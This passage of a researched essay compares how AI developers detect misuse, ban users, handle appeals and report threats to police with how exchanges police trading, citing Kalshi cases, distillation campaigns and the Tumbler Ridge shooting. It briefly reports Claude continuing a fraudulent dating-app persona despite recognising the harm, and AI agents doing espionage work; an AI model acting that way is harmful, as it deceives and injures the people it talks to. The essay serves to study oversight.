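An alert that passes review is about 30 times as likely to be real as one that hasn't been reviewed. But the reviewers also wrongly dismiss 95 real cases, on top of the 50 that the detector missed. At ten minutes each, the reviews take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than nine people working for a year. A developer that repeated the exercise every month would need over a hundred reviewers. They would also read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people each time. If the developer banned every user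 whose alert passed review, it would ban more than two innocent users for each guilty one.

A second AI model could do most of the reading more cheaply. But the 2 per cent figure depends on the second stage recognising the first stage's mistakes. If both models receive only the same murder scene from a novelist's draft, both may classify it as a real plan. The second stage helps most when it has new information, such as the earlier chapters.

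Searching a smaller and more suspicious group also helps. Suppose 10,000 accounts are linked to accounts the developer has already banned, and 100 of them belong to people planning harm. The same detector would catch 95 of those and wrongly flag about 10 others, so about 90 per cent of the alerts would be correct. Developers therefore have good reason to look for links before reading conversations, but this method can't find a user with no connection to anyone.

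These figures are invented, and the 95 per cent is probably generous. Some people planning harm never mention it to a chatbot.

### An espionage group and two fraud networks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations. The September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose activity matches public accounts of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. AI agents carried out much of the work, while people mainly refined the agents' instructions.

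Hacking by AI agents is relatively easy to measure because agents leave fuller logs. Even so, the count of targets covers only what Anthropic could see, and the company doesn't say how it first noticed the group or how long the group had been using Claude by then.

Fraud leaves a less obvious record. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI characters talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real workers, who handled tasks such as live video calls.

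The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that users thought they were talking to humans or that the studio was charging them. In a few conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but carried on in character. The studio used other companies' models to create profile pictures and suggest replies to the workers, so no single developer had the full record.

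Scammers often deal with their victims on another platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services where the scammers contacted people. The network may have reached hundreds of targets. In their messages, the scammers mentioned individuals losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those claims and doesn't know the total losses. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company had already banned scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

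### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Companies routinely distil their own models, training a cheaper model on the original's answers, and training one model on another's answers is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest businesses would exceed. Google also reported that attempts to copy its Gemini models had increased over the previous year, according to Just Security.

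By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and given totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table also shows a rough daily average. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the average assumes that the campaign ran throughout May, June and July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
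| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, some of this traffic came from people who thought they were using another company's model. Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. Anthropic's investigators therefore saw private information from people who had probably never agreed to give it to Anthropic.

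On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They advised American developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to compare activity across model developers, cloud companies and resellers.

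The agencies also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that those answers would be less useful for training. That looks risky because a hospital or software company wrongly suspected of distillation may rely on the deliberately worsened answers without ever finding out, whereas a wrongly banned customer at least knows that something has happened.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded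 accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the foreign ministry's reply didn't address any of the claims about particular companies.

That silence doesn't prove the claims. The companies and agencies that made them hold most of the evidence, and at least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It dates DeepSeek's copying for two of its models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists among the models copied GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

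Some independent evidence suggests that the general practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training an Alibaba model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. Such papers don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or the enormous volumes. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

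### Which search methods carry over from exchanges

Coordinated accounts are the form of AI misuse that most closely resembles a trading abuse. They look suspicious mainly because of how they relate to one another, as did the two Polymarket wallets that passed the same shares back and forth. AI accounts don't trade with one another, so the developer has to link them through shared payment cards, timing or wording. It can then adjust each account's score according to the scores of the accounts linked to it, much as Sirolly and colleagues did with wallets. If it gave equal weight to an account's own score and the average of its linked accounts, as they did, an account that starts at 0.4 and has links to accounts averaging 0.9 would rise to 0.65.

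Network methods can also make an honest user look guilty. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A student who bought cheap access there could get a high suspicion score because of strangers' activity. Network methods help investigators choose which accounts to examine, but a link to suspicious accounts is weak evidence by itself against any one person.

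Developers can also measure distillation much as investigators measure spoofing. Software can count a customer's requests, check how repetitive they are, and compare the results with other customers', as investigators compared Coscia's orders with those of other fast traders. Here, too, honest users can fit the pattern. For example, a university that tests a model on 10,000 exam questions will send many similar requests on a narrow subject.

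The dating apps fit less well. Their messages could be counted, but an honest companion app might produce the same counts. The main difference was what the studio told its customers. An investigator could discover that by downloading the app and reading its advertising, but statistics on the messages would not be enough.

Detecting research that could help make a weapon is like detecting insider trading, because suspicion depends on who the person is. The link to a military institute mattered in the chikungunya case much as a friendship with a takeover lawyer matters when someone buys shares in the target company. But FINRA usually has a public announcement to work back from, and it can ask the company who knew about the deal. An AI developer seldom has a comparable event to work back from and can't make a user's employer answer questions.

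A single dangerous question has no good equivalent in trading. Suppose someone asks what time a particular judge usually leaves the courthouse. The user may be a reporter hoping for an interview, a process server or a stalker, and needs to ask only once, so there may be no repeated requests or second account to detect. A false order does harm by moving a price, and its size gives an exchange some idea of how far the price could move. The harm from a question depends on its meaning and on what the person does with the answer. The developer can refuse everyone, answer everyone or search the user's other conversations for clues, and the exchanges' experience is little help in choosing between these options.

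### What outsiders cannot check

Developers don't publish the share of real misuse that their systems catch or the share of their alerts that are false, but they do publish some test results. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers had cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past its safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The test didn't measure how many real users got past the safeguards or how many misused the model without triggering a classifier.

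The threat reports can't fill this gap, because the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel rather than typical. The jump from 16 million exchanges in February's distillation report to 151 million for Alibaba alone might reflect more copying, better detection, or both. The same report does include some evidence about typical activity. Anthropic searched 30 days of use associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

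A developer could measure some of what it misses by planting test accounts. If testers imitate 200 fraudsters and the system finds 150, it has caught 75 per cent of the test accounts, which cover only the kinds of fraud the testers thought of. The developer could also compare two separate searches of real accounts. Suppose one finds 100 fraud networks, the other finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The first search found half of the second's networks, so it probably finds about half of all networks, which suggests a total of 200. Together the searches found 140, leaving about 60 undetected. The true number would be higher if both searches tended to miss the same networks, for example because those networks mostly used another company's model.

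## Investigating an alert and imposing a penalty

An exchange analyst who receives an alert first looks for an innocent explanation. She checks the trader's past orders and whether news was moving the price at the time, and closes the alert if the trading makes sense. Most alerts go no further. According to Analysis Group, the two outside experts who reviewed Kalshi's trading also examined nearly 900,000 of its surveillance alerts. Kalshi opened about 200 investigations in the year to February 2026. The alerts may cover a different period, and one investigation can draw on many alerts, but the gap is still very large.

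If the analyst can't explain the trading, the exchange asks the trader about it. Traders agree to answer such questions as a condition of access, so refusing is an offence in itself. FINRA can bar a broker from the industry for ignoring its requests, even if it never proves the misconduct it suspected.

CFTC rules then set out what a futures exchange must do before it punishes anyone. It must send a notice of charges that states what the person did and which rule that broke. The person can hire a lawyer, see the evidence and ask for a hearing before a panel, which can't include the exchange's compliance staff and must give its decision in writing. Many people settle instead. The exchange publishes the penalty, and the person has 30 days to appeal to the CFTC and can then go to a federal appeals court. FINRA's process is similar but adds an internal appeal before the case reaches the SEC.

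### Kalshi's first six cases

In August and September 2025, an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast bet about $4,000 on Kalshi markets about the channel's videos. According to Kalshi, its software flagged his repeated wins on bets priced as unlikely. Other users saw the same trades in Kalshi's public data and sent in tips. Staff froze his account before he could withdraw any profit and then found out who employed him. Kalshi reported in its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) that its Disciplinary Committee had found reasonable cause to conclude that he traded on confidential information. The committee also found that he had failed to cooperate. It suspended him for two years, took back his $5,397.58 profit and fined him $15,000.

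Kalshi published that case on February 25, 2026, along with the case of the candidate in the May 2025 videos, who was running for governor of California. The candidate's case had taken nine months, although he admitted the offence early on. The CFTC took no action of its own against either man, which the law firm Katten found unsurprising given the small sums.

The candidate had broken a Kalshi rule that bars people from betting on an outcome they can influence. Federal law has no exact equivalent. Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain in *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* that an exchange may write rules more specific than the statute, but the law then requires it to enforce them. This helps to explain why Kalshi pursued bets of under $100 in April, when it punished three more candidates in cases summarised by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The sixth case,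 published in August, involved the former congressman George Santos.

| Person | Trading | Ban | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate for governor of California | about $200 | 5 years | $2,246.36 |
| YouTube editor | about $4,000 | 2 years | $20,397.58 |
| Matt Klein, candidate for Congress | under $100 | 5 years | $539.85 |
| Ezekiel Enriquez, candidate for Congress | under $100 | 5 years | $784 |
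| Mark Moran, candidate for the Senate | not published | 5 years | $6,229.30 plus any profits |
| George Santos | profit of $17,839.57 | permanent | $71,356 |

Former Congressman George Santos bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, then tried to move the price by making public statements about his plans. Some of the statements were false or misleading, according to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). Kalshi permanently banned him after the CFTC had fined him and banned him from trading for three years, as Dawson (2026) reported in *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos*.

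It is hard to infer a scale from these penalties. All four candidates were suspended for five years, whether or not they cooperated, while the editor, who bet far more money and obstructed the inquiry, was suspended for two. Klein and Enriquez settled and paid several hundred dollars each. Moran refused to settle and paid about ten times as much, but Kalshi hasn't published the size of his bets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference was due to his refusal.

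Moran's case also raises a question about procedure. In its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) against him, Kalshi wrote that he had admitted the trades were improper in a phone call, then refused to settle and stopped replying. Its Compliance Department, which had investigated him, issued the penalty. Kalshi mentioned neither a hearing nor its Disciplinary Committee. He may have had the chance to ask for a hearing and let it pass, but a reader of the notice can't tell. (Kalshi dated the penalty April 21, 2025, before he had placed any of the bets, evidently a slip for 2026.)

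Klein was sponsoring a bill to ban prediction markets, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Suspensions Include State Senator Sponsoring a Prediction Markets Ban*. He had broken the rule, and on the same day Kalshi gave the same suspension to two other candidates who were not sponsoring such a bill. Even so, an exchange has good reason to want someone else to decide a case against one of its political opponents.

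### What so few penalties can tell us

For the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations and five disciplinary actions, which presumably include the three cases it published in April. The penalties came from investigations that began earlier, so the ratio of about 3 per cent isn't a conviction rate. Kalshi's files are numbered, with the editor's as number 1, the three April candidates' as 3 to 5, and Santos's as 6, so Kalshi seems to have published every formal penalty it had imposed by the end of August.

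There are several possible explanations for the rest of the investigations. Some traders were surely innocent, and some cases were still open. Kalshi passed more than 20 to law enforcement. It may also have dropped cases where it believed a trader had broken the rules but couldn't prove it. These explanations imply very different things about how well Kalshi polices its market, and the totals don't show how many cases each one accounts for.

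The totals also don't show how much insider trading Kalshi missed. The people it caught were easy to spot. One had filmed himself, three more were betting on their own races, and Santos was talking publicly about the subject of his bet. The editor took more work to catch, but he won so often that strangers noticed. None of the six cases involved someone who had used a friend's account or spread modest bets over many markets. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* (2026) reported that at least one campaign worker had bet on their own race after Kalshi started a programme to stop this, even though federal election records listed the worker.

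The penalties allow a rough estimate of deterrence. The editor would have kept $5,397.58 if nobody had noticed. Once caught, he lost that and another $15,000. Someone who cared only about money would break even with a 26 per cent chance of getting caught (5,397.58 ÷ 20,397.58) and profit on average if the chance were lower. For the candidate for governor, the break-even chance is 11 per cent. Publicity, the ban and the risk of prosecution also deter insiders, so the true break-even chances are lower. But nobody outside Kalshi knows how likely an insider is to get caught, and Kalshi may not know either.

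Kalshi said it would give the fines to a non-profit that teaches people about derivatives (Fortune, 2026). That choice deserves credit because it prevents Kalshi from using fines to raise money for itself.

### Navinder Sarao

Kalshi's early cases were small and quick by the standards of older exchanges. The best-known slow case is that of Navinder Sarao, who traded stock-index futures on CME from London. He used software to place large sell orders and keep them just far enough above the market price to avoid being filled. The orders pushed the price down, and he profited from the fall.

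According to the FBI affidavit in the criminal case, CME questioned him long before his arrest. In March 2010, it asked him about large orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. He replied that he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. In May 2010, the month of the flash crash, CME told him it expected orders entered before the opening to be genuine attempts to trade. Later that month, he told his broker he had phoned CME and told its staff to kiss his ass.

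He went on trading for almost five more years through a succession of brokers. In 2014 he wrote to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that he was an old-fashioned trader who clicked a mouse and changed his mind quickly. The CFTC's civil complaint alleged that he was still spoofing on April 6, 2015. British police arrested him on April 21. No public record shows that CME had fined or suspended him by then. Prosecutors put his trading profits from 2010 to 2014 at about $40 million. When he pleaded guilty in 2016, he agreed to give up the $12.8 million he had made from his offences. In 2020 an American judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

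In CME's defense, its questions in early 2010 concerned orders placed before the opening, while the trader's main scheme ran during market hours, and Congress had not yet expressly banned spoofing. But by the time the ban took effect in 2011, CME had a record of him treating its warning with contempt, and it could have checked what he did next. Lawyers for a whistleblower said in 2015 that their client, an outsider, had found the pattern in market data and reported it to the CFTC.

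CFTC rules adopted in 2012 deal with part of this problem. An exchange may send the same trader only one warning letter in any 12 months for the same violation, so a repeat offence in that period requires a stronger response. The exchange should also normally finish an investigation within a year. Neither rule would help if nobody checked on the trader again after the first warning.

### Warnings, bans and appeals at AI developers

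AI developers are probably less likely to forget a warning, because they use software to track violations. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* on its European services in 2024 describes a system that tracks each account's violations and automatically warns the user that OpenAI may close the account. If the violations continue, OpenAI can cut off one service or the whole account. It can also impose lighter restrictions, such as stopping a user from sharing a conversation or removing a customised chatbot from its store. It closes accounts at once for the worst offences, such as uploading child sexual abuse material. Staff usually review the individual violations that could lead to closure, and a person handles any appeal.

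Anthropic has similar steps. It says it bans users for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, and for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. For businesses that build on its models, warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so a homework app can get a warning because of what its pupils typed. A banned user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, but Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than normal.

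OpenAI's European figures are difficult to use. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains what the counts in the accompanying spreadsheets include. OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access. If it removes a post and closes the author's account, it counts two actions. Its median response times for broad categories are medians of the subcategories' medians, which gives a rare kind of complaint as much weight as a common one. The letter reports more clearly that OpenAI received no orders from European governments in 2025 to remove illegal content or hand over information. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives headline totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals.

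Anthropic publishes worldwide totals. In the table below, the first row comes from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the others come from the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for late 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, an anonymous user campaign for better appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
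|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at admitting them. The figures also may not count the same thing, since in August 2025 Anthropic described bans for violating its usage policy, while later editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Many of the extra bans may have been for the kind of fake accounts that distillers and resellers open by the thousand.

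About a tenth of appeals succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistakes is probably lower. Only about 3.5 per cent of banned accounts appealed, and an honest user is much more likely to appeal than someone with 500 fake accounts. If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in six months. If the accounts that didn't appeal were innocent as often as those that did, the number was about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two. Anthropic could narrow the range by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, and publishing the result.

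### What a banned user is owed

Most banned AI users get a notice that they broke the rules and a form for appealing to the same company, whereas a futures trader gets charges, a hearing and an outside appeal. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users may get no reply, while a public post sometimes prompts a company to reconsider a ban. This is an advocate's account, but it is believable because people with large followings generally get better customer service.

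European law goes further by letting users challenge certain decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, they can use a platform's own complaints system and then go to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears disputes with social media companies (*Transparency Report*, 2025). These bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. The act also doesn't fit chatbots well, because its rules for platforms mainly concern material that users share with the public. Anthropic reports under it only for certain features of Claude.ai, so a user it bans over a private conversation may have no outside appeal even in Europe.

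Developers have two good reasons for offering fewer procedural protections than an exchange does. First, they may have to act faster. A spoofer costs other traders money, which a court can order him to repay, whereas someone getting help with a poison may kill people before a panel can meet. Second, a ban usually does less harm to the person banned. A broker whom FINRA bars loses his career, but a banned ChatGPT user can open an account with another company the same afternoon.

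The need to act quickly strongly supports suspending an account first, but does little to justify withholding reasons or a proper review afterwards. Exchanges show that a platform can suspend first and still provide both. Kalshi froze the candidate's account the day it saw his video, then took months to decide the penalty. CME Group can shut a trader out for 60 days before it holds a hearing. The law does limit how far a platform can go before a review. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion might have destroyed the firm before anyone found a mistake.

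The argument about severity depends on the user. A mistaken ban is a nuisance for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays, but a small company whose product runs on one developer's model could lose its income within days. Kalshi's cases also suggest that lighter penalties deserve a formal process too. Klein lost access to a betting site over less than $100, and he still got a settlement that specified the rule, the conduct and the penalty.

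The company cannot hold full hearings for 11.4 million bans, and most of the people behind mass-produced accounts would never turn up. But it could offer better appeals. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals take about 66,000 hours, or the work of some 74 full-time reviewers over six months. The reviewer should have had no part in the original ban, and the company should tell the user which rule it thinks they broke and roughly when. An innocent novelist could then explain the murder scene, and the company would not have to reveal how the classifier works or what score triggers it.

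Businesses and people with long-standing accounts should also get a deadline for the answer and, if they lose, a review by someone outside the company. These users have the most to lose, and there are few enough of them to make this practical. Developers shouldn't copy the exchanges' practice of publishing names, since news that somebody lost an account over a conversation about suicide or sex could do more damage than the ban. They could publish the reasoning in difficult cases with the identifying details removed. This would give other users more specific guidance than the usage policy, much as CME Group's published penalties show traders how it interprets its rules.

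## Deciding when to report a user to the authorities

An exchange can ban a trader for cheating but can't search his house or send him to prison, so it has to refer some cases to an authority that can. Under Europe's Market Abuse Regulation, a brokerage firm must report a client to the national regulator without delay once it has a "reasonable suspicion" of insider dealing or manipulation. The duty, which also applies in Britain, covers failed attempts and cancelled orders.

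Reasonable suspicion requires much less evidence than proof. Suppose a client who has only ever bought index funds puts £60,000 into one small company two days before a takeover bid. The firm's analyst looks for a public reason, such as a newspaper tip, and finds none. She can't tell whether he had inside information, but she has enough to report him.

She fills in a standard form called a suspicious transaction and order report, or STOR. She enters the security, the times, prices and sizes of the orders, and the reasons for her suspicion. She also enters the client's name, date of birth, address, employer and account numbers, and any known link to the company whose shares he bought. The firm must keep the client from finding out about the report. If it decides against reporting, it must record why and keep that record for five years. If later news makes an old trade look suspicious, the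 firm must report it then.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority received roughly 4,000 of these reports a year in the early 2020s, most of them about insider dealing. It doesn't routinely publish the share that leads to action, but it usually completes far fewer than 40 market abuse cases a year, which means less than one penalty for every hundred reports. A report can still be useful without leading directly to a case, because only the regulator can see, for example, that three brokers have each reported one small purchase by the same man.

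### Reporting too much

American banks and brokers send FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, suspicious activity reports covering money laundering, fraud and most other financial crime. A broker must file one, normally within 30 days, if it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. The law forbids the broker to tell the customer and protects it from lawsuits over the report.

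FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks file many of these mainly to protect themselves. They can be penalized heavily for failing to report a criminal but rarely suffer for reporting an innocent customer. TD Bank, for example, agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how banks report more doubtful transactions as fines for missed cases rise, until the reports no longer help the government decide whom to investigate. It suggests smaller fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

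In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, said that law enforcement had followed up a median of about 4 per cent of the reports filed by the members it surveyed. That figure may be too low, because the banks wanted lighter duties and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. The tax service's criminal investigators have said that more than 80 per cent of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve someone named in some kind of bank filing. So the database is useful, but it contains millions of reports about people who did nothing wrong.

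### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had no equivalent rule to follow in June 2025, when its software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Management decided not to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, and OpenAI banned the account.

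OpenAI's test for reporting a user was whether the case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to AP (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a human review had not found "credible and imminent planning".

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and shot herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

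The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so in June it was not imminent in the ordinary sense. The reviewers may have applied their test correctly and still reached a terrible result, because the test excluded people who were dangerous but not yet ready to act. A 2018 FBI study of 63 American active shooters found that, among those whose planning time could be determined, about three-quarters had planned for at least a week.

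The wording of the test may come partly from American privacy law. The Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't require a provider to give a user's messages to the government if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

The ban also warned Van Rootselaar that OpenAI had noticed her, while nobody who could visit her knew about it. European brokers, by contrast, must report a client without letting him know.

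British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 21. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible but hard to prove. Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with the police, which might have led them to take the chats more seriously or to decide that the chats added little.

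The province also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. O'Leary's letter mentions the human review but no disagreement. Survivors and others have brought 37 separate claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The chats would show how clear the warning was, and OpenAI has lost a bid to keep them secret (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

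### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary sent her letter on February 26, two days after Canadian ministers met the company. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds OpenAI's software uses to flag violence.

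According to O'Leary, work on the criteria began "several months ago", so at least some of it came before the attack. If OpenAI had looser criteria by January, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found Van Rootselaar's. The letter doesn't mention such a search. A developer that keeps records of cases it reviewed but didn't report, as European brokers must, can go through them again whenever the rules change.

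In April OpenAI published an outline of its process. Trained reviewers look at what the software flags and send a small number of cases for deeper investigation against "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. This wording is the same as in 2025, but OpenAI now accepts less explicit evidence that a case meets the test. The company has not published the criteria, and its transparency page doesn't show how many users it has reported to the police for planning violence.

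OpenAI handles cases of possible self-harm differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring them to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT directs these users to helplines, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked.

### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada requires a chatbot to end the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The bill would not have required OpenAI to call the police.

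The company must also tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police. It must report how many notifications it made, to which forces and in what circumstances. Breaking these rules could cost up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). But a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The public version of this information must omit the circumstances of each notification, and the company can withhold confidential technical information from it.

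The government could later add a duty to report, since the bill lets it prescribe further measures for chatbot users who express violent intentions. The government has left dozens of other issues to regulations, which Geist (2026) criticizes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Other critics think it goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that the disclosure rule will encourage companies to give police private chats that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. That could well happen, because the bill covers any content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of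 death or serious injury, a much lower standard than OpenAI's, and a company that reports few such cases may expect awkward questions.

The bill is not yet law. By December 5, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16.

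### Two calls from Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by September 4. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes these details from the San Francisco Standard's account of the police report.

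About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home. She now faces a second-degree felony charge for making a written threat. The sheriff said she had told investigators she used Claude as a diary (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

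Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A court may have to decide whether a private chat with a machine qualifies when the company's staff can read it.

Both users mentioned a gun and named a target, so even a strict test might have led to a report. The cases are thus little evidence of how Anthropic handles a user who describes shootings for days but names no place or date. They also don't show that Anthropic reports at a consistent speed, since the San Francisco report took more than three days. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

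Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3 to ask for more safeguards against gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want chatbots to refuse information that would help someone commit gun violence. If a user interested in firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a crisis mode that the user can't undo by calling the conversation a role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about guns, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. Finally, they asked companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and audit them.

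The prosecutors objected that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI has said since April that it does notify the police of imminent and credible risks, but this practice is voluntary and OpenAI can change it. The letters, as reported, don't define a "serious" threat, which is the hardest part of the problem. Their mention of crisis teams is helpful, because a police officer is sometimes the wrong person to send.

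### The reports American law already requires

American law does require online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Once a company becomes aware of such material, it must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

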